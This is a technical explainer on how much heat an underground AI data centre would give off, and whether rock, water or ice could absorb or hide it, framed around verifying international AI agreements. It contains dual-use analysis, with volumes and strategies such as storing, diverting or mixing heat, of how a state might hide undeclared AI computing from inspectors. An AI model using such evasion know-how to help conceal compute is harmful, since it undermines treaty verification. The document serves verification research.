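# Waste heat from underground AI data centers: where it can go and whether it can be hidden

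## Why buried computers must shed heat, and how much

A data center houses many computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Underground data centers occupy mines, tunnels or rock caverns, and several companies already run them for ordinary commercial customers. The largest data centers of the 2020s serve artificial intelligence (AI). They hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which can work together for weeks or months to train a single model.

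Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Above ground, the heat usually goes into the air through rows of fans or cooling towers that a satellite can photograph. Burying the computers hides them but does not reduce the heat, which must still pass into rock, water or air and may leave a trace at the surface on the way. This matters to governments considering agreements to limit AI, because they would need a way to find a data center that a party had failed to report.

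### Where the electricity goes

Conservation of energy fixes the size of the problem. Whatever energy enters a data center must either leave it or pile up inside. Write P for the electric power coming in, Q for the rate at which heat leaves, W for power that leaves in any other form, and dU/dt for the rate at which energy accumulates inside. Then

P = Q + W + dU/dt.

For computers, W is close to zero, because a chip doesn't lift weights like a motor or fill batteries like a charger. Its transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny capacitances, and the current heats the material it flows through. Current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off, and that too becomes heat. The information a chip produces leaves as light in optical fibers, at about a milliwatt per fiber, compared with hundreds of watts for one chip. The European company Qarnot Computing has built a business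 on this heat by placing computing nodes in residential buildings, where they work as electric radiators at close to 100% energy efficiency, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026).

Letting heat build up in the cavern helps only briefly. The air in a cavern of 500,000 cubic meters absorbs only about 600 megajoules for each degree Celsius of warming. Computers drawing 100 megawatts (MW) would heat that air by a degree every six seconds if nothing carried the heat off. Metal and walls would slow the rise, but the operator would still have only minutes to act.

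Pumps, fans, power converters and lights also produce heat. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, assumes in its *Methodology* a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, and notes that Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, calculate 1.07 to 1.08 for the best current practice and 1.03 to 1.04 for emerging designs. Some of the overhead heat in a surface building goes straight into the open air, but in a cavern nearly all of it adds to the heat that must be removed, because pumps and fans warm the water and air they move.

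Refrigeration adds to the heat that must be removed. A chiller moves heat from a cold side to a warm side, and the electricity that drives its compressor also ends up as heat on the warm side. If it moves five joules for each joule of electricity, 100 MW of heat becomes 120 MW. The operator can't turn much of this heat back into power. Between water at 55 °C and surroundings at 10 °C, thermodynamics caps the conversion at about 14%, and any electricity recovered becomes heat again once the computers use it. A buried power plant would add even more heat. A typical reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so if a reactor feeds 100 MW to computers in the same mountain, the total heat to remove is about 300 megawatts thermal (MWth, which measures heat flow rather than electricity).

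Outside analysts also use this balance in reverse. Epoch AI counts the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the power of the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the same model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for the building, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method requires analysts to see the equipment and identify it correctly, and a buried site may prevent both.

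### From one chip to a cluster

The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. A hundred thousand of them draw about 70 MW. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) add the rest of the servers and the network switches and estimate a total of about 150 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, with 200 MW as a plausible high figure for denser hardware. Epoch AI derives a multiplier of 1.74 for servers and network together from a newer NVIDIA rack. Applied to the same 70 MW, it gives about 122 MW, so the 150 MW estimate is uncertain by about a fifth.

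Newer chips each give off more heat. NVIDIA gives about 120 kW for a rack of its GB200 generation and 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack at the highest power setting. A slide deck on the generation between them, M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), lists 9,216 chips drawing 19.6 MW, or 2.1 kW each. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allots 5 MW to 1,152 Rubin chips, or more than 4 kW each. Each generation also does more computing per watt, so a given amount of heat represents more AI capability every year. Ruling out 100 MW of hidden heat therefore rules out more computing than it did in 2023, but a site too small for an inspector to notice can also do more than it could then.

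Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, and Colossus 2 second, with about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are for capacity, not measured use, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

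A covert project need not match the record. The reference case throughout is a buried data center that sheds 100 MW of heat for 90 days:

100 × 10⁶ joules per second × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The table compares it with a smaller and a larger site. The chip counts assume 1.5 kW per H100 and 8% overhead. The water flow is the rate needed to carry away the heat if the water warms by 10 °C.

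| Heat rate | Heat over 90 days | In joules | Water flow at a 10 °C rise | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 21.6 GWh | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 0.24 m³ per second | about 6,000 |
| **100 MW (reference case)** | **216 GWh** | **7.8 × 10¹⁴** | **2.4 m³ per second** | **about 62,000** |
| 300 MW | 648 GWh | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 m³ per second | about 185,000 |

Teague and colleagues report that Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At 1.5 kW per chip, that is about 25 MW, or 32 GWh over the whole run, a seventh of the energy in the reference case. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, and a cluster's power draw can dip when work stops. NVIDIA also cautions that a rack's thermal design power is a planning figure and does not predict what a workload will draw. The 100 MW in the reference case therefore means the average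 heat actually released, which at a real site would be somewhat below the equipment's rated power.

### Why warm cooling water helps

Liquid coolant carries most of a modern AI cluster's heat away from the chips. The coolant runs through metal plates on the processors, then through a heat exchanger called a coolant distribution unit, where it passes its heat to a separate loop that serves the whole facility. That loop carries the heat to a heat sink, which is the rock, water, ice or air that finally absorbs it.

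Heat flows unaided only from warmer to cooler, and it flows faster when the temperature difference is larger. The hotter the coolant the chips can tolerate, the more heat a given sink can absorb. Coolant that leaves the chips at 30 °C can warm 10 °C lake water by at most 20 °C. Coolant that leaves at 55 °C can warm it by up to 45 °C, so each cubic meter of lake water can absorb more than twice as much heat. Real heat exchangers fall a few degrees short of either limit. When the sink is outdoor air at 35 °C, an operator who must return coolant to the chips at 25 °C needs a chiller, while one who can return it at 45 °C can use a plain radiator and fans.

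Zhang and colleagues calculated the thresholds by simulating cooling systems with weather data from 57 cities. Cooling without chillers for at least 99.5% of the hours in a year, in every climate zone, requires water to enter the racks at 33 °C or warmer with evaporative cooling and 49 °C or warmer with dry coolers. With dry coolers and 45 °C water, 77% of the world's land area meets the 99.5% standard.

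Chip makers now design close to those temperatures. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* gives an inlet range of 18 to 45 °C. For AMD's Helios racks, the cooling supplier Motivair specifies facility water at 36 °C. The M Computers slides list coolant flows for the GB300 at a supply temperature of 40 °C. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* reports that Rubin servers accept coolant at up to 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C. Engineers have shown that 50 °C is feasible, and one cooling vendor claims 53 °C.

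Warm-liquid cooling helps less when some of the heat goes into the air of the hall instead. M Computers puts the split for the GB300 generation at 87% liquid and 13% air, and the split for Helios is 84 to 16. In the reference case, 13% is 13 MW, which a buried site must either ventilate or collect in a second, cooler water loop. Rubin servers put all their heat into liquid, but NVIDIA's site design still includes a lower-temperature loop for supporting equipment that needs cool air.

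Warm chips also leak more current, so they draw more power for the same work. When Zhang and colleagues added this extra power to the energy used for cooling, the total for systems that evaporate water was lowest at an inlet temperature of 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. It is unclear whether the newest chips also draw more power when warm. NVIDIA says its Rubin processors keep full performance at 45 °C, but this claim does not cover their power draw. An operator whose heat sink is small might accept a few percent more heat to get hotter water.

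Hot coolant lets the operator use less water or a smaller radiator, so there is less equipment to see from outside. But the same amount of heat then leaves in a smaller, hotter stream, which stands out more from its surroundings where it emerges.

### Why a state might bury its computers

Most proposals for agreements that restrict advanced AI rely on each party being able to verify that the others comply. A government that meant to cheat would have reason to build a data center without declaring it as required. Large surface sites are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that main halls, substations, rows of backup generators, chillers and cooling towers are all visible in commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Burying a data center hides the halls and may hide some of the other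 equipment. It would also protect the machines from attack, so burial alone does not prove an intent to cheat. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a likelier route to evasion than pods on the seabed, mainly because technicians can reach the hardware to repair it. They think evasion would be easier still in ordinary-looking industrial buildings, but that both kinds of land site may be easier to detect once built than an underwater one. Heat is one reason to expect this, since a cavern has no surrounding ocean to absorb it.

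### Capacity, signature and attribution

Whether heat would expose such a site depends on three things that discussions of hidden data centers tend to treat as one. The first is capacity, meaning whether the available heat sink can absorb 100 MW for the full 90 days while the chips stay cool enough to work. Capacity depends on physics and geology, so if the sink is inadequate, the project fails or shrinks whether or not anyone is watching.

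The signature is any observable trace that the facility leaves, such as a warm patch of ground, a plume of vapor or melted snow. A sink may absorb the heat easily and still leave a detectable trace, as a small river would. Whether a faint trace can be detected depends on the instrument, the weather and how much the temperature of the place normally varies. For most of the traces that matter here, the instrument is a satellite that senses thermal infrared, the radiation that objects emit at everyday temperatures.

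An observer who finds something unusual must still show that an undeclared data center causes it, and a warm outfall or a steaming shaft has many innocent explanations. Sound is also hard to attribute. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor in the water could pick up the electrical hum of a large seabed data center from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. A complete list of known facilities to compare against would help, but no public list is close to complete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a range of 30 to 79%. The parties' declarations under an agreement would have to supply the rest.

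The operator can store the heat, carry it away or mix it with other heat. A reservoir or the surrounding rock has a limited capacity to store heat. Once it has warmed to the temperature of the coolant, the computers must stop or the heat must go elsewhere, though little may show at the surface until then. A river, an air shaft or a current of groundwater can carry heat away for as long as the flow holds up, but the full 100 MW must come out somewhere throughout the run. Mixing the heat with other heat, for instance in the cooling water of a power station, doesn't reduce the total either, but an observer must then determine whether the station is giving off 100 MW more than its own output explains.

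Real sites would both store heat and move it elsewhere. The rock around a cavern stores heat while conducting it onward, and a reservoir that an operator drains and refills stores heat until the drained water carries it away.

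## How much heat the surrounding rock can absorb

The rock around a buried data center starts out cooler than the computers, so it absorbs some of their heat whether or not the operator plans for it. How much it can absorb depends on how fast heat travels through the rock and how much wall area the operator can warm.

### How heat moves through rock

Heat crosses solid rock by conduction, as warmer atoms vibrate harder and pass energy to their neighbors. Thermal conductivity, k, is the watts that cross a square meter when the temperature falls by one degree per meter of rock. Heat capacity, ρc, is the energy needed to warm a cubic meter of rock by one degree. Thermal diffusivity, α = k/ρc, determines how fast a change in temperature spreads.

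Rock conducts heat poorly. The reference site Engineers Edge gives normal ranges, converted here to metric units, of 1.7 to 4.3 watts per meter per degree (W/m·K) for granite, 1.2 to 4.3 for limestone and related rocks, and 0.9 to 4.0 for shale. Rock salt conducts better, at about 5 W/m·K near room temperature, while soft wet clay is at about 1.5. Copper, by comparison, is at about 400. The ranges for rock are wide because conductivity depends on porosity, whether water or air fills the pores, the share of highly conducting minerals, and temperature, according to the compilation *Thermal properties of rocks*. Heat capacity varies much less, from about 2.0 to 2.5 megajoules per cubic meter per degree.

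The thermal diffusivity of hard rock is about one square millimeter per second, though it varies. In *Temperature-dependent thermal transport properties of carbonate minerals and rocks*, Merriman, Hofmeister and colleagues measured 1.61 square millimeters per second near room temperature for calcite, the main mineral in limestone. The value fell as the sample warmed.

A temperature change spreads roughly √(αt) through rock in time t, where α is the rock's thermal diffusivity. At a diffusivity of 1 mm²/s, that is about 2.8 meters in 90 days. Spreading twice as far takes four times as long.

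*Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers design manual that the military has since withdrawn, recommends assuming that about 10 feet (3 meters) of rock around a chamber absorbs heat during any warm-up longer than 100 hours. It draws on field tests in greenstone with a diffusivity of 1.0. Seasonal temperature changes also move slowly through the ground. In the manual's example, the surface is coldest in early January, and the ground 13 feet (4 meters) down is coldest in early April, about 2,100 hours later.

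### The wall area that 100 megawatts needs

Suppose that the computers push heat into a flat wall at a steady rate q, in watts per square meter. A brief burst of H joules per square meter warms the wall and then soaks inward, so after a time τ the wall is still warmer by

H / (ρc √(πατ)).

A steady load is a long series of such bursts. Adding up what remains of each one at time t gives the warming of the wall,

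ΔT = (2q / k) √(αt / π),

and solving for the load gives

q = (k ΔT / 2) √(π / αt).

Granite with a conductivity of 3 W/m·K and a heat capacity of 2.3 MJ/m³·K has a diffusivity of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. If the wall warms by 30 °C over the 90 days, for instance from 12 to 42 °C, it can absorb 25 watts per square meter. At 42 °C, the wall is still cooler than the coolant temperatures the newest chips accept. The 100 MW reference case would need 4 square kilometers of wall.

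The heat stays close to the wall. At the end of the run, rock 3 meters in has warmed about a third as much as the surface, and rock 10 meters in has warmed by a third of a degree. In total, the rock has absorbed enough heat to warm the first 2.8 meters by the full 30 °C.

The surrounding rock has plenty of heat capacity. The 216 GWh of the reference case would warm 11 million cubic meters of granite, a cube only 225 meters on a side, by 30 °C. But conduction is too slow to carry the heat to the middle of such a cube in three months, so the operator has to spread it over a very large surface.

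Other rocks change the heat load only modestly, because the load varies with the square root of the product of conductivity and heat capacity. The table uses round values typical of each rock.

| Rock | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Diffusivity (mm²/s) | Distance √(αt) in 90 days | Load for a 30 °C rise | Wall for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 m | 25 W/m² | 4.0 km² |
| Rock salt | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 m | 30 W/m² | 3.3 km² |
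| Limestone | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 m | 23 W/m² | 4.4 km² |
| Wet clay | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 m | 18 W/m² | 5.4 km² |

Peavy, Robinson and Dill reported similar figures in *Heating and Air Conditioning of Underground Installations*, a 1958 manual for the U.S. Army. They calculated the steady heat that would warm the air of a rock chamber by 25 °F (14 °C) in 80 days. For three chambers, each 61 meters long, they got 3.4 to 4.0 British thermal units per hour per square foot, or 23 to 27 watts per square meter when scaled up to a 30 °C rise. At that rise, the rock around the largest chamber, about 12 meters wide and 9 meters high, would absorb about 65 kilowatts in total. That is about half the 120 kilowatts that one rack of NVIDIA's GB200 generation gives off.

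The required area grows in proportion to the power but only with the square root of the duration.

| Heat rate | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.11 km² | 0.23 km² | 0.40 km² | 0.81 km² |
| **100 MW** | 1.1 km² | 2.3 km² | **4.0 km²** | 8.1 km² |
| 300 MW | 3.3 km² | 6.9 km² | 12 km² | 24 km² |

Shortening a run therefore helps less than one might hope. The 54-day Llama 3 run, at about 25 MW, would still have needed about 0.8 square kilometers of granite. The rock also cools slowly between runs. If the computers stop after 90 days, the wall is still 12 °C above its original temperature 90 days later, and a second 90-day run could shed only about 68 MW without the wall exceeding the same limit.

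Some mines have this much exposed rock. A worked problem in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual describes a communication center in a limestone space 305 meters long, 219 meters wide and less than 4 meters high, with 178 pillars. Its floor, roof, walls and pillars have a total surface area of about 0.14 square kilometers, enough to absorb 3 MW for 90 days at a 30 °C rise. The reference case would need more than thirty such spaces, or a worked-out mine covering about 2 square kilometers. The operator would still need to bring warm water or air to every part of it. The rooms where people work would absorb almost none of the heat. In the manual's example, the air stays at 21 °C, and after 600 days the rock would be absorbing about 0.2 MW, compared with an equipment load of up to 6 MW.

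### Tunnels, boreholes, wet rock and depth

A curved wall absorbs more heat per square meter than a flat one because the heat spreads out as it moves into the rock. In granite, a tunnel 5 meters across absorbs about 38 watts per square meter over 90 days, about 50% more than a flat wall, but the reference case would still need about 170 kilometers of it. For a hall 20 meters across, the gain is only about 14%, because the heat penetrates 3 meters, which is short compared with the hall's 10-meter radius.

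A borehole 15 centimeters wide, carrying warm water in a pipe, heats a cylinder of rock several meters thick around it. The same theory gives about 136 watts per meter of hole for a 30 °C rise over 90 days. Holes 6 meters apart start to warm one another within that time, which reduces this to about 117 watts. At that rate, absorbing 100 MW would take about 850 kilometers of drilling, for example 8,500 holes each 100 meters long, in a block of about 31 million cubic meters. The calculation leaves out the pipes and the grout around them, which resist the flow of heat, so a real field would need more drilling. Some district-heating schemes store summer heat in borehole fields, so the method works, but 100 MW would require a drilling project larger than the data center. At 10 MW, the total is about 85 kilometers of hole, which is a large but ordinary job.

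Water in the rock's pores helps because it conducts heat better and stores more of it than the air that would otherwise fill them. Evaporation also absorbs heat, but in a closed space that heat returns when the vapor condenses. The Corps manual describes an old underground cold store that engineers wanted to convert, where dehumidifiers collected 3.6 million pounds (1,600 tonnes) of water over 630 days. Evaporating that much water in that time takes an average of about 73 kilowatts. Water flowing through the rock can carry heat away much faster than conduction, so aquifers need a separate calculation.

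Deeper rock can absorb less heat because it starts out warmer. According to Peavy and colleagues, rock 50 to 70 feet (15 to 21 meters) down is at about the average annual air temperature, and below that the temperature rises by about 1 °F for every 100 feet, or 18 °C per kilometer. In many regions it rises faster, by 25 or 30 °C per kilometer. Where the annual average is 10 °C, rock a kilometer down would be at 28 °C or more. From 28 °C, the wall could warm by 17 °C before reaching a limit of 45 °C, compared with 33 °C of warming at 100 meters, and the reference case would need about 7 square kilometers of wall.

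Uncertainty about the rock matters less than any of this. The Corps manual warns that engineers seldom know a rock's diffusivity to better than about 20%, but an error of that size changes the wall area by only about a tenth.

### Four years of heating at Yucca Mountain

The best test of these calculations comes from Nevada, where the U.S. government planned to bury nuclear waste that would give off heat for centuries. Scientists heated a tunnel 47.5 meters long and 5 meters wide in welded tuff, a rock formed from hot volcanic ash. *Estimation of Field-Scale Thermal Conductivities of Unsaturated Rocks From In-Situ Temperature Data* (Mukhopadhyay, Tsang and Birkholzer, 2008) describes nine canister heaters on the tunnel floor, with a combined design power of 67 kilowatts, and fifty rod heaters, totaling 143 kilowatts, in 11-meter boreholes on either side. The heating lasted 1,503 days, from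 December 1997 to January 2002, while about 1,700 sensors recorded the temperature.

After two months, the tunnel wall had warmed from about 24 °C to about 95 °C, a rise of about 71 °C. The conduction formula for a tunnel, applied to the floor heaters alone, gives a rise of 61 to 77 °C, depending on how much heat escaped through the tunnel's bulkhead. The measured rise falls in that range, though the rod heaters must have supplied a little of it.

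The distance the heat spread also grew with the square root of time. In a borehole that ran straight up from the tunnel, rock hotter than 95 °C extended 7.4 meters from the tunnel's center after 24 months and 10.4 meters after 48. Doubling the time multiplied the distance by 1.4, as the theory predicts, even though the team began reducing the power after 27 months. It did so to keep the wall from passing 200 °C, because the surrounding rock could not carry heat away as fast as the heaters supplied it.

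Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then estimated the rock's thermal conductivity from the temperatures. For wet rock, the estimates were mostly between 2.02 and 2.18 W/m·K, close to the 2.0 that earlier models had taken from laboratory cores. For rock that had boiled dry, they were between 1.31 and 1.50, which is 10 to 21% below the core value of 1.67. Small samples can therefore be misleading, but the error is too small to make a 100 MW project feasible. Cooling water for computers would not boil the rock dry. If warm air slowly dried it, however, the wall would absorb roughly a quarter less heat.

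*The cooling phase of the Yucca Mountain heater test* (Tsang, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2003) gives the heaters' average power as about 185 kilowatts. Over four years that adds up to 6.7 GWh, which the reference case would release in less than three days.

The measured wall temperatures allow an estimate that relies little on theory. The heaters' combined 210 kilowatts warmed the wall by about 71 °C in two months, so about 90 kilowatts would have warmed it by 30 °C. Absorbing 100 MW at that rate would take about 1,100 copies of the test, with more than 50 kilometers of tunnel and almost 500 kilometers of heated borehole. That estimate is optimistic, because the rock beside the rods was much hotter than the tunnel wall. Sensors in two holes near the rods, about 3 meters above the level of the tunnel's center, recorded peaks of 160 to 180 °C. The rods were putting out about 320 watts per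 meter of heated length, more than twice what an operator could use while keeping the rock cool enough for computers.

### A century of heat in London's clay

Brakes, motors and passengers have been heating the clay around London's deep Underground lines for more than a century. The clay was at about 14 °C when Victorian engineers dug the early tunnels and now typically measures 19 to 26 °C around them, according to Hackaday's *The London Underground Is Too Hot, But It's Not An Easy Fix* (2024). City Monitor's *London's tube has been running so long* puts the average temperature in the deep lines at 14 °C in 1900 and 20 to 25 °C about 117 years later.

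Very little heat was enough to do this. For a tunnel 3.6 meters wide in clay, a steady load of about 25 watts per meter would warm the wall by 10 °C in a century. At that rate, a kilometer of tunnel would absorb 25 kilowatts, a fifth of the output of one GB200 rack. The real load grew as trains became more frequent, so the clay must be absorbing more than that today, but the figure suggests that even a small constant flow can eventually use up the clay's capacity to absorb heat. Daily and seasonal swings in air temperature matter less, because the clay releases in cool periods most of the heat it absorbs in warm ones. *Heat Transfer in Underground Rail Tunnels* (2007) therefore treats a sudden change in tunnel air temperature and an oscillating one as separate problems.

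Most of the heat in London's Tube has to leave with the air instead of going into the tunnel walls. Trains and fans push air through the tunnels, but Transport for London notes that this removes much less heat when the air outside is warm. Shallow lines stay cooler because they often come out into the open and have plenty of shafts. The rail consultant Christian Wolmar explains in IMechE's *How engineers are fighting back against rising temperatures on the Tube* that air conditioning is hard to add to the deep lines because it would have nowhere to put the heat. A data center that relied on its walls to absorb heat would reach the same point in months, since it produces much more heat per meter of tunnel.

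### How long the heat takes to reach the surface

The heat that the rock does absorb stays hidden for a very long time. Travel time grows with the square of the distance, so if heat takes 90 days to go about 3 meters, it takes about 250 years to go 100 meters, though the first warmth arrives well before that. If an operator deposited the whole 216 GWh of the reference case in granite, 100 meters below one square kilometer of land, the extra heat flow through the surface would peak after about 40 years, at about 0.09 watts per square meter. That is of the same order as the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior and thousands of times weaker than sunlight at noon. The ground would warm by about a hundredth of a degree. During the run itself, the extra flow would be practically zero.

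Heat from a shallower hall reaches the surface sooner and is more concentrated. At a depth of 20 meters, the surface heat flow would peak after about a year and a half, at a little over 2 watts per square meter. At 10 meters, it would peak within months of the end of the run, at about 9 watts per square meter, and could warm bare ground by roughly a degree.

Heat can also escape by routes other than conduction through the overburden. At Yucca Mountain, the bulkhead across the heated tunnel leaked, and *Numerical simulation of thermal-hydrological processes observed at the drift-scale heater test* reduced the simulated heat from the canisters by 20% to account for the loss. Any buried data center has entrances, cable ducts and air shafts, and heat can reach the surface through them within hours, while the heat in the rock above the hall has moved a few meters.

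## Storing the heat in water or ice

Rock absorbs heat slowly because the heat has to travel through it. Water can be pumped, so a reservoir inside the mountain can take the full 100 MW from the start, and the only limit is how much water it holds. The reservoir only delays when the heat must leave the site.

### How much water

The heat that a body of water absorbs equals its volume times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. For a heat rate P that continues for a time t, the volume is therefore

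V = P t / (ρc ΔT),

where ρc is 4.18 MJ/m³·K for water, nearly twice the figure for rock. A cubic meter that warms by 40 °C takes up 167 megajoules, or 46 kilowatt-hours. The reference case needs

7.8 × 10¹⁴ J ÷ 1.67 × 10⁸ J/m³ ≈ 4.7 million m³.

That would fill a tunnel 20 meters wide, 40 meters high and almost 6 kilometers long. An Olympic swimming pool would last 70 minutes.

The 40 °C rise assumes that the water starts at 10 °C, about the temperature of shallow rock in a cool climate, and leaves the heat exchangers at 50 °C, a few degrees below the 55 °C at which the newest servers return their coolant. The operator gets the full 40 °C rise only by keeping hot and cold water apart. Warm water floats on cold, so the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual tells designers to draw from the lowest point of the reservoir and return heated water to the highest. If the water mixes, the whole reservoir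 warms together until it is too hot to supply chips that need coolant at 45 °C. That might happen after a rise of 32 °C, and the reference case would then need 5.8 million cubic meters of water.

The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) gives a rule of thumb that serves as a check. The reservoir volume in cubic feet per megawatt-hour is 57,000 divided by the temperature rise in degrees Fahrenheit. For a 40 °C rise, this gives 22 cubic meters per megawatt-hour, or 4.8 million cubic meters for the reference case. The manual also assumes that a real reservoir achieves 90% of its ideal capacity, which raises the total to 5.4 million. The surrounding rock would reduce the volume needed, since around caverns 20 meters wide it would absorb roughly a sixth of the heat over 90 days.

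By the same manual's figures, boiling the water would cut the volume needed to less than 0.4 million cubic meters. But the steam has to be vented, so the site would release the heat instead of storing it.

### How much ice

Ice absorbs 334 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts, without getting warmer. Absorbing the reference case's heat by melting alone would take 2.3 million tonnes of ice, which occupies about 2.5 million cubic meters. If the operator also let the meltwater warm to 50 °C, 1.4 million tonnes would be enough.

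Solid ice is awkward to use because water has to flow past it. The Corps manual describes a single cylinder of ice held in the middle of its chamber, with water running down the gap around it. A mixture of ice and water is simpler, but ice fed in at one end of a long reservoir floats, packs together and jams. The manual's solution is a screw conveyor running the length of the reservoir, just above the ice. In the experiments it cites, ice made up 40 to 50% of the mixture by volume. At 50% ice, and with the water warming to 50 °C after the ice melts, the reference case would need about 2.2 million cubic meters of reservoir, a little under half the volume for plain water.

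Peavy and colleagues included a section on using an ice reservoir as a heat sink in their 1958 manual. In one of the Corps manual's worked examples, a reservoir that starts at 50 °F (10 °C) lasts 289 hours. Chilling the water to the freezing point first extends this to 390 hours, and adding ice extends it to 631 hours, or 26 days. Ice roughly doubles how long a given cavern lasts, so a reservoir that would run out in a day without ice would still run out in two or three days with it.

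### Cheyenne Mountain and the sealed military site

The United States built the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado in the 1960s, under about 600 meters of granite, as a command center that could keep working through a nuclear attack. Reservoirs inside the mountain cool its generators and their exhaust (Christian, *Combat Divers submerge inside Cheyenne Mountain*). Accounts of their size differ. *Touring CMAFS an eye-opening experience* (Jensen) lists three reservoirs, for diesel fuel, drinking water and industrial water, with a combined capacity of more than 4.5 million gallons (17,000 cubic meters). *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* (Military Communications and Electronics Museum) lists four water reservoirs that hold 1.5 million gallons (5,700 cubic meters) in total.

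If the larger figure were all water and could warm by 40 °C, it would absorb 0.8 GWh, which the reference case releases in eight hours. With the smaller figure, the water would last less than three hours.

The complex itself produces far less heat than that. GCN (1998) put its air conditioning at 2,250 tons. A ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kilowatts, so the equipment could remove at most 8 MW. The staff were already turning the cooling down because desktop computers had replaced mainframes. At 8 MW the larger reservoir would last about four days, or less if the site were running on its own diesel generators, which also give off heat. Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) reports that the complex had enough food and water for hundreds of people for more than a month. The reservoirs could absorb the site's heat for that long without fresh water only if the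 average load stayed near 1 MW.

Military engineers planned for sealed periods of hours to weeks. Garg (1973), in *An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources*, considered shallow-buried sites with loads of 100 to 500 kilowatts and expected them to run sealed for "perhaps not more than two weeks or so." He thought ice might be very costly for more than a few days. A worked problem in the Corps manual describes a site that gives off 2 million British thermal units per hour (about 0.6 MW) for 10 days while its reservoir warms from 11 to 38 °C. If the rock absorbs none of the heat, the reservoir needs about 4,500 cubic meters of water. A 100 MW data center would produce the same amount of heat, 141 megawatt-hours, in under an hour and a half.

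Both the loads and the durations are small because a command center seals itself only to keep people alive and communications working until an attack is over, and then it can reopen its vents. In peacetime it cools itself through ordinary towers or radiators. When an attack comes, operators following the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual shut down the tower fans and switch the pumps to the stored water. The store covers an emergency of limited length, whereas an AI training run is planned to run at full power for months. These precedents show that sealed cooling works, but they provide little evidence about whether it works for 100 MW.

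### The cavern store at Vantaa

A civilian project in Finland comes closer in size. Vantaa Energy, which supplies district heating to the city of Vantaa, is building a store that will hold heat from one season to the next. Vantaa Energy's *Varanto* gives a planned volume of 1.1 million cubic meters, a capacity of 90 GWh and a completion date of 2028, and describes the store as the largest of its kind in the world. Energy-Storage.news' *Million cubic metre 90GWh thermal storage project in Finland could begin construction* (2021) gave 2026 as the expected date. According to Vantaa Energy's *World's largest thermal energy storage to be built in Vantaa, Finland*, the store will have three caverns, each about 20 meters wide, 300 meters long and 40 meters high, with their floors 100 meters below ground. Pressure will keep the water liquid at up to 140 °C.

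At 90 GWh, the store could take 100 MW for about 37 days, but server coolant could not heat the water enough to reach that level. The three caverns hold 720,000 cubic meters (the 1.1 million includes process facilities), so storing 90 GWh in them alone would mean warming the water by more than 100 °C. With a 40 °C rise, they would hold 33 GWh, or 14 days of heat in the reference case. A heat pump could raise the temperature, but it would add heat of its own. Vantaa Energy avoids this limit by heating the water directly with two 60 MW electric boilers, according to New Atlas, along with waste heat from industry. The boilers alone would need about a month to fill the store.

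| Store | Volume | Temperature range | Heat absorbed | Time at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case, water | 4.7 million m³ | 10 to 50 °C | 216 GWh | 90 days |
| Reference case, ice (melting only) | 2.5 million m³ | 0 °C | 216 GWh | 90 days |
| Vantaa, as planned | 1.1 million m³ | up to 140 °C | 90 GWh | 37 days |
| Vantaa caverns, filled by computers | 0.72 million m³ | 10 to 50 °C | 33 GWh | 14 days |
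| Cheyenne Mountain, larger figure | 17,000 m³ | 10 to 50 °C (assumed) | 0.8 GWh | 8 hours |
| Corps of Engineers worked problem | about 4,500 m³ | 11 to 38 °C | 0.14 GWh | 1.4 hours |

### Which loads storage can cover

The next table gives the volume of water needed at a 40 °C rise.

| Heat rate | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,200 m³ | 36,000 m³ | 155,000 m³ | 0.47 million m³ |
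| **100 MW** | 52,000 m³ | 0.36 million m³ | 1.6 million m³ | **4.7 million m³** |
| 300 MW | 155,000 m³ | 1.1 million m³ | 4.7 million m³ | 14 million m³ |

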